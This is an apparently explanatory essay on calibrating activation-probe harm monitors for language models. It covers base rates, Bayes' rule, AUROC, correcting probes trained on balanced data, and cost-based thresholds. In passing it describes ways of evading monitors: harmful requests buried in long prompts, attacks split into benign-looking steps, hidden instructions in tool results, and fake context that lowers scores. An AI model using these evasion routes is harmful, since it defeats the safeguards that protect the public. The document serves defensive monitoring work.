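# Base rates of malicious use and the calibration of activation-based harm monitors

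## What an activation monitor measures and what it leaves out

An activation-based harm monitor is a small classifier that computes a harm score from a large language model's internal state while the model processes a request. Developers build these monitors to catch people who try to use a model for cyberattacks, chemical weapons and similar ends. Google already runs them on its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels et al., *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). When the score passes a threshold, the system can refuse the request or send it to a classifier that uses more compute or to a human reviewer. The same score can mean near-certain misuse on one service and a probable false alarm on another, because services differ in what share of their requests is harmful.

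A security analyst cleaning up an infected network and an attacker trying to build a similar worm may type the same question into a chat service, word for word: "How does this worm copy itself from one machine to the next?" The answer that helps the analyst contain the damage also helps the attacker cause it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a shorter example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which can be the first step towards a patch or a break-in.

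A language model computes its internal state from the text it is given. If two people send the same message, with the same earlier conversation and the same operator instructions, the internal state is the same for both, apart from hardware rounding, and so is the monitor's score. A sender's job or an employer's permission can affect the score only if someone states it in the text. Some monitors also score the model's reply, which can vary by chance, but that variation doesn't depend on who asked.

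### How a probe turns activations into a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer, and in a large model it has several thousand entries. The activation also depends on the preceding tokens, so the activation for "copy" in the worm question differs from the one for "copy" in a question about printers.

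A probe is a classifier that takes these vectors as its input. To train one, developers collect requests, label each as harmful or benign, run them all through the model and save the activations. A fitting procedure then finds one weight for every entry of the vector, so that harmful examples tend to come out high and benign ones low. For an activation with entries x₁ to x_d, a linear probe computes a weighted sum

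z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and passes it through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −4 gives 0.02. The share of harmful requests among those scoring 0.88 may differ from 88%, even though the score looks like a probability. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that their own probes were imperfectly calibrated. To select the cases on which a probe was least certain, they took the scores closest to the median rather than those closest to 0.5.

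A request has many tokens but needs one decision, so the probe must also combine its results over tokens, either by averaging them or by taking the highest. Kramár and colleagues tested linear probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or among whole code repositories. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, since a few suspicious words hardly move an average over so much text. A probe that took the highest point of a running average missed under 2%, but it also flagged nearly 14% of long benign prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe, because longer text has more chances to produce a stray high value. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, guard against these values by averaging over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, because a single flag in their system cuts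 off the rest of the reply.

Probes take very little computation to run, because the model already computes the activations in order to answer and the probe adds only the weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues put this at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small for a language model, has to process the text from scratch and needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many. An operator can therefore run a probe on every request.

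### Counting the errors

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and a probe with a fixed threshold sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All requests | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, here 100 in 10,000 or 1%. The detection rate, which many papers call the true positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, 90 in 100 or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign requests that the monitor flags, 99 in 9,900 or 1%. The flag rate is the share of all requests, harmful or benign, that the monitor flags, 189 in 10,000 or 1.89%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 90 in 189 or about 48%.

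The false positive rate in this table is 1%, but 52% of flags are wrong, and the two figures are easy to confuse. The detection rate and the false positive rate each come from a single row, so neither changes with the number of benign requests, as long as the requests are of the same kind. Precision depends on two rows. If ten times as many benign requests came in, the monitor would flag 990 of them, and precision would drop to 90 in 1,080, or about 8%, with the same probe and threshold. Bayes' rule gives the general formula for this dependence.

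McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half of the examples were positive, and their best probe detected 43% of these at a false positive rate of 1%. Because the sets were balanced, about 43 of every 44 flags were correct. At the same rates, only about 1 in 24 flags would be correct in a service where one request in 1,000 is positive.

An operator can read the flag rate from the logs. To measure any of the other quantities, someone has to decide which requests were harmful, and people use "harmful" in two senses.

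### Harmful content and malicious intent

A request can be harmful because of what it asks for, whoever asks, or because of what the requester means to do with the answer. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, separates these two senses with the formula H = h(T, I, C). Whether a request counts as harmful depends on its text T, the intent I behind it and its context C, which includes the requester's role, the target and any authorization. A probe has access to T, but to I and C only where the text reveals them.

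Training labels have nearly the same limits, because the people or models assigning them usually work only from the text too. Cunningham and colleagues label a whole exchange as positive if it contains harmful content that calls for a refusal, under written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the Gemini probes, security experts labelled "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" as an attack, and a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked as benign. A student on a security course might well type the first question, but the label records only the type of request. The labels used by McKenzie and colleagues are even less tied to intent, because their probes are meant to detect any conversation in which the text points to possible serious harm. One of their positive training examples is an angry complaint about safety on a building site, from someone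 who plainly wants to prevent an accident.

Some datasets label intent, but mostly as the prompt expresses it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious "using only the prompt". It also shows how much judgments of intent can depend on wording. Two prompts asked for exactly the same figures on igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, and OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that read like a plan. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark that varies intent while holding the underlying task as constant as possible, also needs a different prompt for each intent. The exception is *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, which pairs one unchanged query with two motives. A person who asks how to make fire without matches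 is preparing for a camping trip in one version and planning to destroy evidence in the other. Annotators could tell the two apart because they were given the motive, but a probe that received only the query would give both the same score.

When the wording does differ, a probe may still pick up the topic more than the action. Schwarz trained a simple probe on each of five models, using openly harmful requests and ordinary instructions, which are easy to separate. He then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. At a threshold set to catch about 95% of the original harmful requests, the probe on one Llama model flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 legitimate ones. The other four probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the legitimate requests. Yet no probe flagged more than three prompts in a standard set of 250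 harmless ones, many of which a crude filter might mistake for dangerous.

The activations may still contain the distinction. After training on the matched pairs, probes on three of the models ranked a random harmful request above a random legitimate one at least 98% of the time. Part of this improvement probably comes from verbal habits in the pairs, which language models had drafted, because a classifier that used only words and two-word phrases managed about 95%. Still, what the score measures clearly depends heavily on the labels. Better labels can teach a probe to separate analysing malware from deploying it, but they cannot help with the worm question, because the analyst and the attacker use the same words.

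The base rate of harmful content is the share of requests that ask for something the policy forbids. A high score from a good monitor raises the probability of forbidden content above that rate. But among people who send identical text, the score adds no information about intent. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask the worm question on a security firm's internal tool means harm, and one in five on an anonymous service. The probability of malicious intent is then 0.1% on the internal tool and 20% on the anonymous service, both before and after the monitor runs, however accurately it recognises content. Across requests in general, the score gives some information about intent, but only to the extent that attackers ask for different things than other people do.

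Content rules can rest on a judgement about who usually asks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company's safeguards allow a search for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic blocks the second because it is "more commonly an offensive technique", though it accepts that some people have innocent reasons for doing it. In effect, Anthropic has estimated a base rate of malicious intent for each activity and used it to decide what the rules block. That estimate may be sound for the general public but quite wrong for a company whose staff routinely examine compiled malware.

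A request with harmless content can also serve a malicious purpose. Trajectory Labs, a firm that tested the same model's safeguards for Anthropic, reported 11 possible breaches. In ten of them, the testers split an attack into individually defensive or educational requests that the policy allowed, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Four of these ten attempts ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. A monitor that scored all of those requests as benign would have matched its labels. Information about the requester has to come from another source, such as the identity checks OpenAI uses to give verified defenders a different set of safeguards.

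### Requesters and requests

"One in 1,000 is malicious" can refer to people or to requests, and the two figures may lie far apart. Suppose that a fraction m of accounts is malicious, that each of these sends a requests a week of which a fraction h is harmful, and that every other account sends b requests, all of them benign. Harmful requests then make up

m·a·h / (m·a + (1 − m)·b)

of the traffic. Let one account in 1,000 be malicious and let ordinary accounts send 20 requests a week. If each malicious account sends 500 requests and 80% of them are harmful, the harmful share of traffic is about 2%, twenty times the share of malicious accounts. If each malicious account sends 20 requests like everybody else and only one of them is harmful, the share is 0.005%, or one request in 20,000.

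A malicious user may send many harmful requests or very few. Someone trying to get around a safeguard will send many variants. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system, attackers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. These attackers were testers looking for a way through, so the figure gives at most an idea of the scale. A careful criminal may instead hide one harmful question among weeks of ordinary use. If requests are labelled by content, a student's question about SQL injection also counts as harmful, even though the student is not malicious.

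The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per prompt or per person. The main probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of benign security questions that resemble attacks. If errors were independent, a person who sent 20 ordinary prompts would have a 13% chance of at least one false flag, and an analyst who sent 20 of those security questions would have a 75% chance. But an analyst's questions resemble one another, so the errors probably cluster, with some analysts getting many flags and others none.

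## Probability theory: why one score implies different risks on different platforms

Bayes' rule determines how much a monitor's score changes the probability that a request is harmful. The rule is simplest when written in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1.

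### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let H stand for "the request is harmful", B for "the request is benign" and s for the score, and read the vertical bar as "given". A request with score s is harmful or benign with these probabilities:

P(H | s) = P(s | H) · P(H) / P(s)

P(B | s) = P(s | B) · P(B) / P(s)

P(s) is the share of all traffic that gets this score. Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels it:

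P(H | s) / P(B | s) = [P(s | H) / P(s | B)] × [P(H) / P(B)]

The odds that a request is harmful, given its score, equal the prior odds (the odds before the score is known) times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the score is for a harmful request than for a benign one. The prior odds come from the base rate, which differs between platforms. The monitor's likelihood ratio for a given score stays the same across platforms as long as harmful requests are similar on each, and benign requests are too.

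People often leave the base rate out of this product. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, describe a puzzle about a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to a night-time accident says the cab was blue, and a court finds that the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, and the odds of a blue cab before the testimony are 15/85. Multiplying them gives odds of 12 to 17 that the cab was blue, a probability of 41%. Most people answer 80%, which is the reliability of the witness.

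People with medical training also neglect base rates. Tversky and Kahneman report a survey that asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School how likely a person with a positive test result is to have a disease, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. Almost half said 95%. Only 11 gave the right answer, which is about 2%.

A monitor that flags 90% of harmful requests and 0.1% of benign ones is 0.9/0.001 = 900 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a benign one. The table shows this monitor's results for a million requests on each of three hypothetical platforms: a vetted platform that checks who its users are before admitting them, a general chat service, and an anonymous service that anyone can use without an account.

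| | Vetted platform | General chat service | Anonymous service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harmful requests | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 9 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Benign requests flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| Harmful share of unflagged requests | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Nearly all traffic is benign on all three platforms, so the monitor wrongly flags about the same number of requests on each. The number of harmful requests among the flags differs, however. A flagged request on the vetted platform is slightly less likely to be harmful than a request picked at random on the anonymous service. An unflagged request on the anonymous service is ten times as likely to be harmful as a random request on the general chat service.

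Catching more harmful requests would hardly improve these figures. If the monitor caught all of them, precision on the general chat service would rise only from 8.3% to 9.1%. If it still caught 90% but wrongly flagged a tenth as many benign requests, precision would rise to 47%.

The ratio of 900 is an average over all scores above the threshold. If higher scores point more strongly to harm, the ratio is lower than 900 for a request just above the threshold and higher for one far above it. A reviewer who sees the score therefore has more information than one who sees only the flag.

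### Psychological tests and intrusion alarms

Clinical psychologists faced this problem decades before anyone monitored a language model. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to show the limits of predicting any rare event. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test must at least produce more correct decisions than a psychologist could make from the base rate alone. They wrote that nobody could check this for most published tests because base rates were "virtually never reported".

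On two of the three platforms, an operator would make fewer mistakes by letting every request through than by using the example monitor. On the general chat service, letting everything through causes 100 mistakes per million requests, all of them harmful requests that got an answer. Blocking every flagged request causes 1,010, because the monitor misses 10 harmful requests and flags 1,000 benign ones. On the vetted platform, using the monitor raises the number of mistakes from 10 to 1,001. On the anonymous service, it cuts the number from 10,000 to 1,990. Drummond and Holte apply the same test to machine learning in *Severe Class Imbalance*, where they argue that a useful classifier has to do appreciably better than always choosing the more common class.

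This count weights every mistake equally, so it is a poor guide to whether an operator should run a monitor. Answering one request for a nerve agent could do more damage than wrongly refusing 1,000 questions. But the count does show that 99.9% accuracy is not in itself a reason to use a monitor on a platform where ignoring it would be right 99.99% of the time.

Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues mistook the probability of a test sign given a diagnosis for the probability of the diagnosis given the sign. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later tested for this error experimentally. Someone using a monitor would make the same error by reading a 90% detection rate as a 90% chance that a flag is right. On the anonymous service nobody would notice the mistake, because both figures happen to be 90%. On the vetted platform, the chance that a flag is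 right is 100 times smaller.

Computer security has the closest parallel to harm monitoring, since an intrusion detector also searches a large volume of ordinary activity for a few attacks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. If every ten records are grouped into one event, the base rate is 2 intrusions in 100,000 events. A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one benign event in 100,000 would be correct in about two-thirds of its alarms. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be correct. But if it raised a false alarm on one benign event in 1,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only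 about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits what an intrusion detector can do. He compared published test results with his requirement of 70% detection at one false alarm in 100,000. Several detectors had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to the requirement. He acknowledged that the frequencies were his own assumptions, and the tests used different kinds of data. His conclusion still holds for any rare event, because the odds before an alarm are so low that only a very large likelihood ratio can make up for them. Since the detection rate can't exceed 100%, a ratio that large requires a very low false alarm rate.

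*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper from operations research, counts users instead of events. It says that so few users are hackers that a user flagged by even a good detector may still be more likely innocent than not. Acting on every alarm is then expensive, but the detector is useless if its alarms are ignored.

### Correcting a probe trained on balanced data

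Harmful requests are too rare in real traffic for developers to train a probe on a random sample. A sample of 200 requests from the general chat service would have a 98% chance of including no harmful ones. Developers therefore collect harmful and harmless requests separately, often in equal numbers. Schwarz, for instance, fitted his probes on 100 of each.

In a balanced set, the odds of harm before scoring are 1 to 1. If the scores are calibrated on that set, so that 99% of the requests scored 0.99 are harmful, the odds implied by a score equal its likelihood ratio. A score of 0.99 implies odds of 99 to 1, so its likelihood ratio is 99. On the general chat service, the odds of harm before scoring are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying these odds by 99 gives odds of 99 to 9,999, or a probability of just under 1%.

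The correction is even simpler on the weighted sum z that the probe computes before it applies the sigmoid. This sum is the logit of the score, the natural logarithm of its odds:

z = ln(score / (1 − score))

Since multiplying odds means adding their logarithms, the correction for a platform with base rate π is a single addition:

corrected z = z + ln(π / (1 − π))

A score of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of z = 4.6. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the added term (the log-odds of the base rate) is −9.2, so the corrected sum is −4.6, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.01. If the share of harmful examples in the training set, πₜ, was not one half, the operator also subtracts ln(πₜ / (1 − πₜ)).

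| Score on balanced data | Vetted platform | General chat service | Anonymous service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.9999 | 9% | 50% | 99% |

On the general chat service, all the scores that matter lie above 0.99. An operator who rounds scores to two decimals would log both 0.996 and 0.9999 as 1.00, even though 0.996 corresponds to a 2% probability of harm on that service and 0.9999 to 50%. Logging z instead would preserve the difference.

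Elkan (2001) proved this correction for any pair of base rates in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. He noted that it relaxes a basic assumption of machine learning research, that a classifier's training and test examples come from the same population. If developers don't know the eventual base rate, Elkan considers a balanced training set reasonable, since anyone can compute the right probabilities once the rate is known. A company that supplies one probe to many platforms could train it on a balanced set and let each operator add the correction term for its own traffic.

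Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the same formula for any number of classes and call it well known. They add a method for estimating the new base rate from unlabelled data when it is unknown. In one test they trained small neural networks on balanced artificial data and applied them to sets in which 10% of cases belonged to one class. The networks classified 90.1% of cases correctly without correction and 94.0% after correction with the true base rate. The test supports the formula, but it does not show how accurate the correction is at the much lower base rates found in harm monitoring, such as 1 in 10,000.

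Adding the same number to every sum doesn't change the order of the requests, so the correction doesn't help a monitor tell harmful requests from benign ones. An operator who flags the top 0.1% of traffic will flag the same requests with or without it. The correction is useful because it gives the operator an estimate of the risk to weigh against the downsides of refusing or reviewing a request.

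The corrected probability also depends on how well the probe is calibrated on the balanced set. Suppose that an overconfident probe's sums are all twice as large as they should be. A request that should score 0.99 then scores 0.9999. On balanced data, this is an error of about one percentage point. After the correction for the general chat service, however, the probe's estimate is 50% when the true probability is 1%. Elkan describes a similar fault in naive Bayes classifiers, an older and simpler type, which tend to rank examples correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding a working threshold for them by experiment.

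### When the correction fails

The correction replaces the base rate and keeps the likelihood ratios. It is exact if platforms differ in their share of harmful requests but the distribution of harmful requests, and that of benign requests, is the same on every platform. This condition is called label shift. Elkan assumes it, as do Saerens and colleagues, who call it a natural requirement because it holds if developers choose training examples only by label. For example, a medical researcher satisfies it by picking patients at random from the sick and from the healthy.

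Developers of probes rarely use a random sample of the requests people send to a particular service. Schwarz instead took his openly harmful requests and ordinary instructions from two existing datasets, AdvBench and Alpaca respectively. The likelihood ratios can therefore be wrong for a service even before its operator combines them with a base rate.

A monitor's false positive rate can change when the mix of benign requests changes. Some benign requests resemble harmful ones, such as a defender's question about how an attack works, and researchers call these hard negatives. If hard negatives make up 1% of benign traffic on the general chat service, and the monitor flags 1% of them and 0.09% of other benign requests, its overall false positive rate is about 0.1%. On a vetted platform for security teams, where half of the benign requests are hard negatives, that rate would rise to about 0.55%.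 The likelihood ratio of a flag would drop from 900 to 165, and precision would fall from 0.9% to less than 0.2%, or about one correct flag in 600.

Such a platform would be worse off because it would receive both fewer harmful requests and more benign ones that look harmful. The two are likely to go together, since the people a company vets for access to sensitive help often do legitimate work that resembles an attack. The tenfold difference in the example is realistic. The main Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a gap of about that size between ordinary prompts and benign security questions.

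Schwarz's five probes each flagged at least 69% of the legitimate requests in his matched pairs, so even if they had flagged every harmful request, a flag's likelihood ratio would have been at most about 1.5. For the Llama model it was 1.01, so a flag barely changed the odds that a request was harmful. An operator who used the much higher ratio from the original training data would have greatly overestimated the risk, even with an accurate base rate.

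Attackers can phrase harmful requests in ways that the training data lacks. If new wording cuts the example monitor's detection rate from 90% to 20%, precision on the anonymous service falls from 90% to 67%. The harmful share of unflagged requests changes more, rising from about 0.1% to 0.8%, so passing the monitor barely lowers a request's chance of being harmful below the 1% base rate. Axelsson found this weakness in a large evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the American military's research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, but false alarm rates did not rise to match. He suspected that false alarm rates held steady only because the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic.

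*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* offers a partial fix for this problem. Base-rate corrections may fail when the classes themselves change, so its method splits each class into subclasses, assumes that only their shares change, and estimates the new shares from unlabelled data. For a harm monitor, hard negatives could be one benign subclass and casual questions another, and their shares would have to be estimated for each platform. This would suit the vetted platform for security teams, but it wouldn't help with an attack phrased unlike anything in the existing subclasses. Whether label shift holds well enough has to be tested for each probe.

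### Why AUROC hides the base rate

Researchers often sum up a probe's accuracy in one number, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. With S⁺ for the score of the harmful request and S⁻ for that of the benign one, and ties counted as half,

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

AUROC compares a randomly drawn harmful request with a randomly drawn harmless one, so it does not depend on the base rate. If label shift holds, the example monitor has the same AUROC on all three platforms, while its precision ranges from 0.9% to 90%.

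The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability just defined. Thresholds that flag 30% of benign requests count towards the area as much as any others, although no operator of a large service could use them. Axelsson had to cut off the horizontal axis of his curves at 5% for the weaker detectors and at 0.01% for the stronger ones, because the relevant part was too small to see on a full scale.

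If the scores of harmful and benign requests follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 detects 22% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.99 detects 58%. Detecting 90%, as the example monitor does, requires an AUROC of about 0.999. On the general chat service, these three monitors have a precision of 2.2%, 5.5% and 8.3%. These are rough estimates, since real scores need not follow bell curves. Two probes with the same AUROC can therefore detect very different shares of harmful requests at low false positive rates.

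Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. On a benchmark of high-stakes inputs, a monitor that combined activations with visible text had an AUROC of 0.957. With a threshold set in advance for a 5% false positive rate, it detected 64% of the positive cases. If the actual false positive rate was also 5% and one in 10,000 inputs was positive, only about one flag in 780 would be correct.

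Another of Gao's monitors read the activations of an agent that had just received a tool result with hidden malicious instructions, and predicted whether the agent would carry them out. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it missed all 38 cases in which the agent carried them out at least once. This test was stricter than the AUROC, which compared single attempts. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the whole case. Gao also treats the result as provisional, because the plan had called for at least 40 positive cases. Still, the result shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can miss every positive case when the threshold is set for few false alarms.

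AUROC depends on the kind of requests in the test, though not on the base rate. Schwarz's probes scored between 0.996 and 0.999 on openly harmful requests and a standard harmless set, but between 0.70 and 0.86 on his main set of matched pairs. A high AUROC on easy contrasts can therefore hide how rare harmful requests are on a platform and how hard its benign requests are to classify. It is more useful to report the detection rate at a stated low false positive rate, measured on traffic like the operator's own, because the operator can combine both rates with a base rate to calculate precision.

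### Can a monitor read the risk from activations alone?

If the same score can mean a 1% risk on one platform and 50% on another, it seems that nobody can read the risk of a request from the model's activations. Gao proves formally that activations hold no information about the requester that the input lacks. Let O be everything the model receives, Y the label (harmful or benign) and A the activations. A fixed model computes A from O, so A = f(O). Anyone who knows O can work out A, so A adds no information about Y once O is known, or I(Y; A | O) = 0. Any decision rule that uses A can therefore be written as a rule that uses O, with one extra step to compute A.

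A monitor that reads only the activations gives the same input the same score on every platform. If the probability of harm for that input is 1% on one platform and 50% on another, the score is wrong on at least one of them. More training data or a more complex probe can't fix this.

Pooling traffic from several platforms doesn't solve the problem either, though it can make the scores look calibrated. If the three example platforms contribute a million requests each, the monitor flags about 12,100 requests, of which about 9,100 are harmful. A score of 0.75 for every flag would match the pooled data. A calibration test on that data would not reveal that the probability that a flagged request is harmful is 0.9% on one platform, 8.3% on another and 90% on the third.

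Probes can still be useful under Gao's proposition. A probe may find information in the activations that a small text classifier would need much more data or computation to extract from the text. The probe can then outperform the classifier even though it has no information that the text lacks. Gao warns against treating this result as evidence that the activations reveal hidden intent.

The proposition also depends on what O includes. The model usually receives more than the user's latest message. An operator's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, might read "You assist the malware analysts of a hospital group", and earlier messages may show someone working on an infected server. All of this affects the activations, which may well contain enough information to identify the platform. Gao notes that anyone who leaves such material out of O has to say so,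 since the activations may then contain information that O does not.

A probe can use these clues only if its training data connects them with harm. Bare requests include no system prompts, so a probe trained on them can't learn that connection. If developers include system prompts but collect equal numbers of harmful and benign requests from each platform, they remove the difference in base rates that the probe would need to learn. They could preserve it by pooling traffic from all the platforms, then randomly sampling the harmful requests and the benign ones separately. Most of the harmful examples would then come from the anonymous service, and the probe could learn to associate that service's system prompt with harm.

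Operators can also give the monitor the platform as an input. For platform k with base rate πₖ, the monitor adds ln(πₖ / (1 − πₖ)) to the probe's sum. This is the correction derived above, with a different constant for each platform. The worm question would then get the same probe score on both platforms but a different risk estimate on each, without retraining. If the platforms also differ in their benign requests, the monitor needs separate likelihood ratios for each platform too.

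The same score implies different risks on different platforms if the probe's input doesn't reveal the platform, but this isn't true of monitors in general. If the labels record harmful content, the base rate matters only because the probe makes mistakes, so it matters less for a better probe. To reach 90% precision on the vetted platform while detecting 90% of harmful requests, the probe could wrongly flag only one benign request in a million, which is demanding but possible in principle. If the operator cares about intent, the base rate would still matter even if the probe classified content perfectly.

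Clues in the text are also easier to fake than a platform label from the operator's own records. Anyone who can write the system prompt or the earlier messages can claim to be a malware analyst, but doing so doesn't change those records. Once attackers learn that the claim lowers their scores, more of them will make it, and its likelihood ratio will drift towards 1.

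## Decision theory: setting a threshold from the base rate and the costs of error

Correcting a score for the base rate gives an operator a rough probability that a request is harmful. The operator must then decide how high that probability has to be before the system acts, which depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If answering a harmful request does 10,000 times as much damage as refusing a benign one, even a very small probability of harm justifies a refusal.

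### The least-cost rule

Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, which means acting against a benign request, and C_FN the cost of a miss, which means answering a harmful one. For a request with probability p of being harmful, answering has an expected cost of p · C_FN and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP. Refusing is cheaper if

p · C_FN > (1 − p) · C_FP.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) · C_FN gives a condition on the odds of harm:

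p / (1 − p) > C_FP / C_FN.

By Bayes' rule, these odds equal the likelihood ratio of the score times the prior odds, π / (1 − π). Dividing by the prior odds gives the least-cost rule:

likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π.

The threshold for flagging a case depends only on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false positive, so neither cost has to be estimated on its own. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives Elkan's version of the rule, which is to flag a case if p, the probability that it is malicious, exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false positive, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much, it is about 0.01%. For a given cost ratio, the threshold is the same on every platform, but the likelihood ratio needed to reach it varies with the platform's base rate.

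| | Vetted platform | General chat service | Anonymous service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Required likelihood ratio if a miss costs 10 times as much | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Same threshold as a score on balanced data | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| Required likelihood ratio if a miss costs 10,000 times as much | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Same threshold as a score on balanced data | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

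The example monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 900. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false positive, refusing every flagged request is worthwhile on the anonymous service, not quite worthwhile on the general chat service, and does far more harm than good on the vetted platform. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, refusing is worthwhile on all three. Meehl and Rosen counted all mistakes equally, which means refusing when the probability of harm is above 50%.

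*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) gives a more general form that also includes the costs of correct decisions. In that form, C_FN is the difference between the cost of answering a harmful request and the cost of refusing it. A refusal may not prevent all the damage, because the attacker can turn to another model. If a refusal prevents only half the damage, C_FN is half as large and the required likelihood ratio doubles.

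The formula also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) found that the threshold with the lowest cost on a validation set of edits was consistently higher than the theoretical one. When a false positive cost more than 30 times as much as a miss, the best threshold reached 1, and the classifier was no longer useful. The classifier was probably overconfident at the top of its range, which is the part that matters most for a harm monitor.

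### When the rule blocks nearly everything

On the anonymous service, with a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the required likelihood ratio is 0.01. The operator should therefore refuse by default and answer a request only if its score is at least 100 times as probable for a benign request as for a harmful one. Answering a random request on this service has an expected loss equal to 100 false positives (1% of 10,000), while refusing it has an expected loss of less than one.

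The example monitor's flags can't provide that evidence. It leaves unflagged 10% of harmful requests and 99.9% of benign ones, so the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, ten times too high. The policy with the lowest expected loss is therefore to refuse every request. Answering unflagged requests would make sense only if the monitor caught more than 99% of harmful requests at the same false positive rate.

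An operator who uses the full score instead of the flag can do better. If benign and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor as accurate as the one in the example would refuse 13% of benign requests under this rule. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 would refuse 40%, and one with an AUROC of 0.95 would refuse 79%. These estimates depend on the far tail of the harmful distribution, where attackers who disguise their requests would do the most damage.

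An operator in this position would gain more from changing who can use the service than from adjusting the threshold. If identity checks cut the base rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the required ratio rises from 0.01 to 10, and most benign users get their answers. The drawback is that some people can't or won't identify themselves. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that its identity-based programme "may not be a good fit for everyone".

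A miss that is bad enough has the same effect where harm is rare. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false positive, the required ratio on the general chat service is also 0.01. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company explains that it expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months.

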